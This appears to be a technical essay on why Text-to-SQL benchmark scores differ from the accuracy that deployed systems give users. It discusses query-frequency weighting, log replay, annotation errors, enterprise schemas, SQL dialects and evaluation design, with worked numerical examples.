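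$$A_p - \sum_c q_c\,\bar{a}_c = \sum_c q_c\left(A_c - \bar{a}_c\right)$$

Matching corrects the shares $q_c$ but not the difference in brackets. At the wholesaler, questions about regional sales and about one customer's spending both need a join, some filters and a sum, so they probably fall into a single category that holds 70% of the questions. System A gets about 91% of those right. If it gets only 75% of the benchmark's questions in that category right, perhaps because they concern unfamiliar subjects such as flights and football leagues, this category alone will make the matched score 11 points too low.

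Matching the mix of categories also doesn't ensure that a test repeats templates. About 39% of SQLShare's queries repeat the template of an earlier one, but a test could match SQLShare's mix of categories exactly without using any template twice. Storing checked queries would not raise a system's score on such a test. System C, which gets 60% of questions right without a stored example, would score 60% under any mix of categories, although the wholesaler's staff would soon see it answer well over 80% of their questions correctly.

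SQLyzr can also generate extra questions in the subcategories where a system does worst. These help developers find faults, but adding them to a matched test changes its mix of questions and lowers the average score.

### Production queries that count once each

Gwimm and Eisenach (2026), in *Beyond the Harness*, built a test from SQL that a major online retailer runs in production. They started with about 100,000 recurring query profiles, each containing a query and records of its use, and kept 5,176. To be kept, a query had to use a table from the business area they were studying and have run successfully at least once in the past three years. If a profile had several versions, they kept only the latest.

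Dropping old versions removes the near-copies left when somebody edits a query, but not all repetition, because two teams could keep separate profiles for much the same report. Repeated runs of an unchanged query appear only in the usage records, which include how often it runs and how many consumers it has.

Gwimm and Eisenach use those records only to choose which past queries to summarize for the model. Their score weights every query equally, so an hourly report counts as much as one that last ran two years ago. They could also have published a weighted score without labelling anything new, although run counts would give an hourly job 730 times the weight of a monthly one. The number of consumers would probably be a better guide to how many people depend on the answer.

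The test also contains no questions from users. Qwen Coder 3-30B, one of the two language models that Gwimm and Eisenach tested, wrote each request from its query. The queries average about seven intermediate steps and five source tables, which is more like a scheduled data job than a sales manager's question. An assistant for the retailer's managers might receive very different requests.

The test environment also lacked access to most of the tables needed to run the queries, so the main score measures how closely the structure of the model's SQL resembles the original. If a model leaves the region filter out of the wholesaler's sales query, the structure remains similar but the query returns the national total instead of the region's. Gwimm and Eisenach could check results for only 102 queries. On these, summaries of past queries raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 25.5% to 33.3%,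 or eight more correct answers, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

### Questions from a live system

*Evaluating the Data Model Robustness of Text-to-SQL Systems* (Fürst, Kosten and colleagues, 2024) started with real questions instead. The researchers put ValueNet, a Text-to-SQL system, online around the 2022 football World Cup and let the public ask about a century of tournaments. They logged 5,900 questions between November 21 and December 31, 2022. Several hundred people used the system over the whole deployment.

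The researchers removed duplicates, questions in other languages and questions that weren't about football. They then grouped the rest by topic and dropped questions that closely resembled the most central one in their group. They say this avoids labelling near-identical questions, such as who won the World Cup in 2014 and who won it in 2018. Those two questions share a template, so the method removed repetition that a stored query could handle.

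About 1,000 questions were left. Fürst and colleagues wrote SQL for these on one version of the database and for 400 of them, selected with SQL difficulty in mind, on two other versions. The resulting benchmark has 400 questions with SQL for each of the three schemas, 300 for training and 100 for testing.

The schemas differ because the researchers redesigned the database to suit the questions people asked. The original schema stored each match with a home team and an away team, but users hardly ever mentioned that distinction. To find the score between Germany and Brazil, a query had to allow for either team being at home. The last schema stores each match twice, once from each team's side, so the query needs only one version of the condition. The table shows each system's best accuracy on the 100 test questions.

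| System | Original schema | First redesign | Second redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| T5-Picard with key information | 38% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16% | 14.5% | 15% |

With 100 questions, the standard error of a 40% score is about 5 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The effect on the SQL is clearer, since the same 100 questions need 46 "extra hard" queries under the original schema, 52 under the first redesign and 36 under the second. The mix of SQL categories in a log therefore depends partly on the schema, which is another reason not to treat that mix as a measure of what users want.

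The best score of 41% is far below the Spider record at the time, 91.2%. The models are old, but the selection method also makes the test harder than the users' questions were, as Fürst and colleagues acknowledge. The systems reached up to 77% on easy queries and only slightly above 20% on extra hard ones. If half of the users' questions were easy, and a system answered 77% of those and 41% of the rest correctly, it would have answered 59% correctly overall.

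The researchers released the raw questions along with the labelled ones, so another team could measure the real mix by assigning each raw question to a labelled template and counting the questions in each. The team would have to check the assignments by hand, because a question about 2014 and one about 2018 score as almost identical on similarity but need different constants in their SQL.

Some of the questions that shaped the redesigned schemas may also be in the test, so the test may not be fully independent of the design. A company that improves its system by reading the log, then tests it on the same part of the log, would get too favourable a result.

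### The same method on BIRD and on a company's data

A direct way to check whether a benchmark result transfers is to run the same method on the benchmark and on a company's own data. Egorova (2025), in *Query-Log-Informed Schema Descriptions and their Impact on Text-to-SQL*, did this at MotherDuck, a cloud data warehouse company. Her method uses past queries to write a short description of each column, including how people usually filter and combine it, and gives these descriptions to the language model with the schema.

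For BIRD, Egorova tested on 500 development questions and treated the other 1,039 as the query log. For MotherDuck's own warehouse, she split the log by date, using 6,631 earlier queries as history and taking her 50 test queries from the later part. She included only queries that employees had entered through MotherDuck's web interface, to avoid automatically generated ones.

This table shows accuracy before and after adding descriptions based on patterns in the log.

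| Data and prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen 2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, schema only | 34.8% → 36.8% | 20.2% → 18.4% |
| BIRD, schema and sample values | 42.2% → 44.0% | 28.2% → 22.4% |
| MotherDuck, schema only | 36% → 52% | 18% → 8% |
| MotherDuck, schema and sample values | 42% → 52% | 12% → 4% |

The descriptions raised Gemini's score on BIRD by about 2 points, or 3.2 when they were written in a different way. On MotherDuck's data, Egorova found gains of 16 points without sample values and 10 with them. A developer who had tried the method only on BIRD might have decided it wasn't worth using. But in every row, the descriptions changed scores in the same direction on both datasets, helping Gemini and hurting Qwen.

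The 16-point gain is eight more correct answers out of 50. If the descriptions fixed eight answers and spoiled none, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. If they fixed 12 and spoiled four, the p-value is 0.08. So the gain on MotherDuck's data is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

More repetition in the log may explain part of the larger gain. Each expression, such as a filter or a calculation on a column, appears about 11 times on average in MotherDuck's log, compared with about twice in BIRD's. But the two tests differ in other ways. MotherDuck's had over 130 past queries for each test question, while BIRD's had about two. The MotherDuck schemas tested were also larger, averaging 213 columns compared with 72 in BIRD.

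Egorova also chose the 50 queries because they used columns with ambiguous names, where she expected descriptions to help most. The gain across all of the company's questions would probably be smaller. If a fifth of the questions involved such columns and gained 16 points, while the rest gained 2, the overall gain would be 4.8 points. She removed similar queries, so the test can't measure how much the descriptions would help with the questions employees ask most.

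Egorova could separate some of these causes by cutting MotherDuck's history to about 100 queries, roughly BIRD's ratio of past queries to test questions, and rerunning the same 50 questions. If most of the gain disappeared, the amount of history would be the main reason for the difference. If it remained, the ambiguous columns would be a more likely explanation.

Gwimm and Eisenach also tried their method on public data, using 300 questions from BEAVER. Adding summaries to raw past queries raised the number of correct answers from 19 to 27, which could be chance (p = 0.12). They attribute the weaker result to BEAVER's lack of usage records. Overall accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of questions. It was 48% for single-level queries and about 1.5% for deeply nested ones, so a test with equal numbers of each would average about 25%, instead of the 6% to 9% they measured.

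### Replaying a log in order

The wholesaler could avoid many of these problems by replaying its own assistant's log. It would pick a cut-off date, load the system with queries that staff had checked by then, and feed it the later questions in the order they arrived. Developers would use only the log from before the cut-off to tune the system or redesign the schema.

Jivani and colleagues estimated the bank's match rate by imagining its questions arriving one at a time, and a replay would measure that rate directly. The result would depend on how soon each query is checked. Suppose a manager asks ten questions from one new template in an afternoon, changing only the region. If an analyst checks each query immediately, nine of the ten questions will match one already in the store. If the analyst checks them the next morning, none will. A random split would put about five of the questions in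 the store and five in the test, and all five test questions would match. At the bank, an administrator inspects the SQL for every question, so short delays are realistic there. An assistant that answers within seconds may have no one checking its queries.

The test should keep repeated questions, because removing them changes the weights. Sampling can keep the labelling manageable. Fürst and colleagues estimate that annotation took about one person-month. If that covers all of their roughly 1,800 question-and-query pairs, each took about five minutes, and labelling all 5,900 questions for one schema would have taken more than three person-months. A random sample of 400 questions, with repeats left in, would have been enough to estimate the accuracy users experienced, to within about 5 percentage points. Common templates appear more often in a random sample, so it needs no separate weighting.

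The wholesaler would also need to add some rare questions and give them less weight in the total. It could still run the system on every question in order, so that the system builds up the same history as it would in use, and have an analyst label only the sampled ones.

Evaluations should report results for matched and new questions separately, along with the share of each. Suppose system C receives 500 questions after the cut-off date. 350 match 60 stored templates, and C gets 90% of them right. The other 150 each use a different new template, and C gets 60% of those right. Its accuracy is 81% if every question counts equally, and 68.6% if every template does. A rival that scores 75% on both groups would rank below C by the first measure and above it by the second. A company whose match rate differs from the wholesaler's could estimate C's accuracy on its own questions by using its own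 rate to weight the 90% and 60%.

The questions in a replayed log depend partly on how the old assistant answered, and more labelling can't fix that. If the assistant misunderstood a manager, the log may contain three attempts at the same question. A better system would have answered the first, and the manager wouldn't have made the other two. A good answer might also have prompted a follow-up question that the log doesn't contain. To find out how people respond to the new system, the wholesaler has to let some of them use it.

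### Comparing scores with what users do

Few publications report both an offline score and users' reactions for the same system. The most detailed is *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*, which describes LinkedIn's chatbot. Experts from ten product areas supplied 133 test questions, most with more than one acceptable answer, and later rated the chatbot's replies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
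| Test answers that experts rated correct or close to correct | 53% |
| Test answers that at least found the right tables and most columns | 77% |
| Surveyed users who rated the queries very good or excellent | 39% |
| Surveyed users who rated them at least a pass | 95% |
| Chat sessions in which the user pasted the chatbot's code into the editor | 33% |

The figures are compatible, but they don't show that the test predicts use. The experts rated individual answers, while surveyed users gave an overall opinion, and people who had given up on the chatbot may not have replied. The 33% includes sessions where someone only wanted to find a table, so it understates how often people used a query they had asked for. A pasted query could also be wrong. The experts found a wrong filter in 24% of answers and a wrong join in 4%, and a manager could easily miss a wrong filter if the total looked plausible.

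*SQLord* (2025) reports results for a system before and after its launch in two business applications. Offline, the system reached 86.5% execution accuracy on a real-world dataset, a gain of 35.2% over the underlying Qwen model alone. After launch, the gains were 15.6% for a customs assistant and 16.4% for a product-selection tool. These live gains are less than half as large, but they were probably measured against a stronger baseline, since a working application is likely to have had something better than plain Qwen in place.

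Voluntary feedback from the football deployment is weak evidence of how often users got good answers. Users gave 174 thumbs up and 949 thumbs down, so only 15% of votes were positive. That seems close to the 20% to 25% that ValueNet later scored on the labelled test, but at most 19% of the questions received a vote, and people may be more inclined to vote when something goes wrong. Depending on how users would have rated the other answers, the share of good answers could have been anywhere from 3% to 84%.

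None of these comparisons shows whether weighting by frequency would have brought the offline score closer to users' experience. To test this, the wholesaler could have an analyst mark the answers to a random sample of live questions each week, then check whether the weighted or the unweighted replay score was closer to the analyst's score. For each question, it should also record whether a stored template matched and whether the user kept the result, corrected it or asked again. To compare two systems, it could assign staff to them at random so that neither system tends to get easier questions.

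Users' acceptance of answers shouldn't replace the analyst's marks. Staff are less likely to notice mistakes in answers to rare questions, so counting accepted answers as correct could make the system look better on those questions than it is.

### Labelling without a gold query

A question that arrives in production has no gold query. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that execution accuracy is impractical in production without a lot of annotation. Execution accuracy also requires a database to run the gold query and the model's query on, which may be unavailable when several customers share a system or the schema keeps changing. If the wholesaler replays a question from March, it needs the data as they stood in March, or at least has to run both queries on the same later copy.

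Many companies use a language model as a judge instead. *Schema on the Inside* (2026) describes a test on 30,000 real user queries that the model hadn't seen in training, far more than people could label by hand. Its "semantic accuracy" covers only queries whose generated SQL ran without an error, so readers also need to know what share ran. If 90% run and the judge approves 95% of those, users get an answer the judge approves 85.5% of the time.

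Judges also make mistakes, which can understate the differences between systems. Suppose a judge approves 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time would score 80%, because the errors cancel out, but one that is right 60% of the time would score 65%. The measured gap would be 15 points instead of 20. An analyst can estimate the judge's error rates by checking a sample of its verdicts. The sample should include both matched and new questions, since a judge may be more reliable on familiar ones.

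*BenchPress* (2025) describes a tool for companies that have SQL logs but no matching questions. A language model suggests a description of each logged query, and a person corrects it. This saves experts' time and lets a company test models on its own data without publishing anything. The resulting questions may still sound like descriptions of SQL, as they do in other benchmarks that start from queries.

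Privacy prevents outsiders from repeating most of these tests. Companies can't usually publish their SQL, but they could publish how many questions use templates that occur once, twice, three times and so on. They could also report the length of the period and the system's accuracy on matched and new questions. None of these numbers contain table names or constants. Jivani and colleagues published part of such a count for the bank. If a few more companies did the same, researchers would have a range of realistic match rates to use in their tests.

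## Other causes of the gap between benchmark and deployed accuracy

Even with such counts, a company couldn't attribute the whole gap between a leaderboard score and the accuracy its users see to missing query frequencies. Some gold queries are wrong, company databases are larger and follow private rules, SQL differs between database products, and data changes. Some of these causes make benchmark scores too low and others make them too high, so their effects can offset each other.

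### Wrong gold queries

The best measurement of wrong gold queries comes from *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026), a paper from Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois. Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, an official selection from the development set. They also found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public gold SQL (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs entirely on Snowflake.

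An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on each database and wrote a report on each question. Human experts reviewed the agent's flags and confirmed 228 of 274 for BIRD and 70 of 79 for Spider 2.0. They then looked for similar mistakes elsewhere in the same databases and added errors that an earlier BIRD audit had found.

One BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but its gold query uses a column that includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0 query swaps latitude and longitude.

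The error rates also include ambiguous questions, so they don't mean that more than half of all verdicts are wrong. To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them and retested 16 open-source systems. On average, a system gained 16.4 correct answers and lost 8.0, so its score rose by about 8 points. The order changed a lot:

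| System | Rank with original questions | Rank with corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32. With 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the rankings before and after correction may be moderately similar or unrelated. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the result can't show which system would rank first today.

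After the annotators' errors were corrected, CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, largely because its queries had been right where the annotators' were wrong. In several cases, the annotators had counted duplicates when they should have counted each item once. CodeS-15B's accuracy fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had received credit for queries with the same counting mistake.

Models may learn such mistakes from their training data. Thinking Machines found flaws in 61.1% of about 2,500 BIRD training items. Training a Qwen model on corrected items instead of the originals raised its accuracy by 16% on a corrected BIRD test and by 12% and 14% on two parts of Spider 2.0.

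Other audits also find that wrong labels often make systems look worse than they are. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, attribute over two-thirds of apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA to flawed labels. In Spider, *SQLoom* (2026) found 163 cases in which the scorer rejected a correct query, but only 31 in which the gold query's logic contradicted the question. Both audits started from apparent failures, so they would have missed wrong queries that earned credit. Jin and Zhu's retest covers both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted queries, and still shows a net increase in measured accuracy.

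Wrong gold queries can't explain why systems do worse at companies than on BIRD, because correcting them would raise most benchmark scores and widen the gap.

Frequency weighting can magnify a labelling mistake. If an error in the wholesaler's gold query for regional sales caused all of system A's correct answers on that template to be marked wrong, A's plain mean would fall from 65% to 46%, but its weighted score would fall from 79.5% to 32%. An analyst checking a replayed log should therefore start with the gold queries for the most common templates.

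### Larger schemas and private business rules

Text-to-SQL accuracy is lower on company databases than on Spider and BIRD. The databases in *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) come from a university, a research laboratory and a residential facility, and average 101.5 tables each, compared with 5.1 in Spider.

Security rules limited Chen and colleagues to one month of query logs and reports, which yielded 254 usable queries. Students and database administrators wrote questions for these queries. The researchers also extracted 594 templates for parts of queries by blanking out table names, column names and constants. GPT-5.2 filled in and combined these templates to produce another 8,874 queries, which experts checked.

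ReFoRCE, an agent that explores columns and votes among several answers, has the highest score in BEAVER's current version, 11.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues contrast this with 62.9% for the same method on Spider 2.0. But the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* site lists that score for ReFoRCE with o3, so the two scores differ in model as well as benchmark. Both models are much less capable than the best current models.

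Hints give a better idea of what makes BEAVER hard. These are ReFoRCE's average scores across seven models:

| Information supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and automatically retrieved tables | 9.5% |
| Correct tables, joins and columns | 18.9% |
| The above, plus business facts and a breakdown of the question | 25.9% |

Finding the right parts of the schema accounts for about 9 points, but even with all the hints, ReFoRCE fails on nearly three quarters of the questions. In a sample of the remaining errors across methods, 46.8% involved the structure of the SQL, such as grouping rows incorrectly. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from complex queries, not just from bigger schemas.

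Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. ReFoRCE averages 32.0% on simple queries that require a business fact, 7.2% on complex queries and 5.4% on complex queries that also require business facts. Its overall score implies that simple queries make up only about 9% to 15% of the synthetic set. If they made up half of an office's questions, accuracy would double to about 19%, but no mix of these three groups could raise it above 32%.

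In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) focus on private business rules. They took questions from user logs in areas such as finance and human resources, kept the complex ones, and had experts write the SQL. The 1,066 questions are probably harder than the original workload. However, the 15 groups of databases contain only 35 tables in total, so finding the right table is a much smaller problem than in BEAVER.

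The best system, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 15.9% with long business documents and 21.4% with short notes on the relevant rules. Liao and colleagues also compared it with human experts on 212 of the questions:

| Information supplied with the schema | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Question and long document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Question and short notes | 20.3% | 84.0% |

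When the experts received the right rule, most of their failures disappeared. Claude Code improved much less, so missing information explains only part of its low score.

Documentation could also link a template's frequency to a system's accuracy on it. Suppose a company has notes for only the most common fifth of its templates, and those templates account for 80% of questions. If a system matched the experts' 84.0% with notes and 33.5% without, its accuracy would be 73.9% weighted by frequency, but 43.6% if every template counted equally. With Claude Code's scores, the figures would be 17.5% and 8.9%. Common templates could instead have worse documentation, because staff may never write down what "net sales" means if everyone in the office already knows. None of these studies measures whether common templates are better documented.

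Spider 2.0 shows that a benchmark with large schemas can still become easy for current systems. XLANG Lab reported a score of 17.1% in early tests with OpenAI's o1-preview, and the abstract of *Spider 2.0* gives 21.3%. By May 2026, the Snowflake leaderboard had an entry at 93.97%, according to *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026).

The benchmark's databases are less private, and its queries use fewer tables, than its reputation suggests. *Argo-Bench* (2026) reports that 69.5% of the Snowflake questions use public data from Google's BigQuery. Among the 276 questions with public gold SQL, 75% read no more than two tables, counting a table split into pieces as one. XLANG Lab has released the expected answers, so developers can tune their systems against them. The lab updated the gold queries after Jin and Zhu's audit, so the 62.8% error rate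 the audit found may not apply to the 2026 scores.

High scores on Spider 2.0 may not carry over to a company's own data. Three systems that scored 63–73% on its Snowflake version scored 27–37% on a new test set from the software company DevRev. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* notes that developers had optimized the systems for Spider 2.0. The paper labels the accuracy measures for the two test sets differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

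### SQL dialects and changing data

Spider and BIRD mostly use SQLite, but companies use many other database products, each with its own SQL dialect. If the wholesaler ran Oracle and asked for its ten biggest customers, a query ending in `LIMIT 10` would fail. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of error as an example and explains that Oracle expects `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`.

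*ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) contains 550 questions written for six artificial Oracle databases. The table shows accuracy when the prompt includes schema hints. Queries that don't run count as wrong.

| Tables per database | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.9% | 87.4% |
| 48–52 | 51.3% | 65.4% |
| 168–177 | 50.7% | 55.1% |

Accuracy falls as the schemas grow, but the questions also change, since only the two larger groups have questions about hierarchies, such as the levels of an organization. All the scores are for Oracle, so they don't measure how much harder Oracle is than another dialect. Mishra and colleagues loaded the same data into PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQL Server, so they could isolate the effect of the dialect by running equivalent questions on all four systems.

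Invalid SQL seems to be a fairly small part of the problem. Of GPT-4o's 243 failures, 170 were queries that ran but returned the wrong result, while 43 (about 8% of all questions) were syntax or other Oracle errors, some involving wrong column names. Dialect may also cause some of the wrong results, since Oracle treats empty strings as NULL.

An agent that can test its queries may handle different SQL dialects well. *ProSPy* (2026) scored 60.15% on the version of Spider 2.0 that mixes BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite, and 60.51% on the Snowflake version. When the same framework used other models, scores on the two versions also differed by no more than about 3 points. Dialect errors should matter even less for questions matched to a stored query, because a stored query that works is already in the right dialect.

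Changing data mostly makes benchmark scores too low. Some Spider 2.0 databases update continuously, but the expected answers come from an older copy. In Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*, the company examined 32 answers from its own tests that didn't match the expected result:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Changed data | 20 |
| Differences between database products | 5 |
| Missing database | 3 |
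| Mistake in the query | 4 |

In one case, the number of users had changed from 465 to 467, so a query that was right on current data counted as wrong. Emergence AI had a reason to blame the benchmark because it was judging its own system's mistakes, but it listed every case. Its revised benchmark, Spider2-E, drops 23 of the 547 questions, or about 4%.

A user who wants the current number would accept 467, so this kind of change doesn't lower deployed accuracy. A change in a column's meaning is more serious. Emergence AI found postal codes replaced by city names, and a stored query that filters on postal codes would then fail every time someone reused it. At the wholesaler, such a change to a column used by the regional sales template would affect half of all questions.

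### Separating frequency from the other causes

Comparing Spider with BEAVER changes nearly everything at once. Chen and colleagues give these averages:

| | Spider | BIRD | BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables per database | 5.1 | 6.8 | 101.5 |
| Columns per database | 25.7 | 72.5 | 869.4 |
| Joins per query | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Length of SQL in tokens | 22.0 | 37.3 | 316.7 |

The databases also differ in dialect and in whether models could have seen them during training. More importantly, all three benchmarks count each question equally, so a lower score on BEAVER isn't evidence that query frequency matters.

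None of the enterprise benchmarks includes the query frequencies needed to reweight it. Chen and colleagues kept only templates that appeared often in the logs, but they removed duplicates and don't report the counts. Akgül and colleagues, whose system learns from past queries, had to create substitute information from BEAVER's schema files because it has no query log. EntSQL started from real question logs but doesn't include how often questions recurred. Mishra and colleagues wrote ESQ-Bench's questions themselves, and XLANG Lab's description of Spider 2.0 gives no usage counts.

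A company with its own test set could separate the effects. Let $\bar{a}^{\text{bench}}$ be a system's plain mean on a benchmark and $\bar{a}^{\text{own}}$ its plain mean across the company's templates. The difference between the accuracy users get and the benchmark score is

$$A_p - \bar{a}^{\text{bench}} = \left(\bar{a}^{\text{own}} - \bar{a}^{\text{bench}}\right) + K\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(p, a^{\text{own}}\right)$$

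The bracketed difference includes the effects of schemas, business rules, dialects, wrong labels and everything else that changes between the two tests. The covariance term is the effect of weighting by frequency.

Suppose system A scores 88% on Spider. At the wholesaler, its plain mean is 65% and its frequency-weighted accuracy is 79.5%. The other causes lower accuracy by 23 points and frequency raises it by 14.5, so users see a gap of only 8.5 points. The share of this gap that comes from frequency can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage, because frequency makes the gap smaller.

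Repeated questions may be easier, as they were in BIRD, so measuring the benefit of stored queries requires more care. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) groups test questions by their distance from a bank of solved examples. On its Spider-based test, a model trained on the bank scored 90.1% on the closest group and 33.3% on a much more distant one. Without the bank, the scores would have been 67.2% and 38.9%, a 28-point drop, so about half of the 57-point drop with the bank reflects harder questions. The BIRD-based test avoids this problem by using groups on which the model has similar accuracy before it receives any examples.

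The wholesaler could apply the same idea to its own log. It would freeze a copy of the database, check the gold queries, and keep the model, dialect and documentation the same throughout. It would then make three comparisons:

1. **Weights.** Score one set of answers twice, with equal weights and with each template's share of the log. The difference is the effect of frequency weighting, and measuring it requires no extra model runs.
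2. **Stored queries.** Run the same questions with no stored queries, with queries for other templates on the same database, and with queries for the matching templates. The improvement between the last two runs shows the benefit of a matching template beyond general knowledge of the database.
3. **Documentation.** Repeat the weighting test with equally good notes for every template. If the effect of frequency shrinks, common templates were probably doing better because staff had documented them better.

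Small samples could still mislead. Suppose matching queries fix 60 answers out of 400 and spoil 20. Accuracy then rises by 10 points, with a standard error of about 2 points if the questions are independent. Questions that share a template aren't independent, so the wholesaler should calculate the standard error with questions grouped by template.
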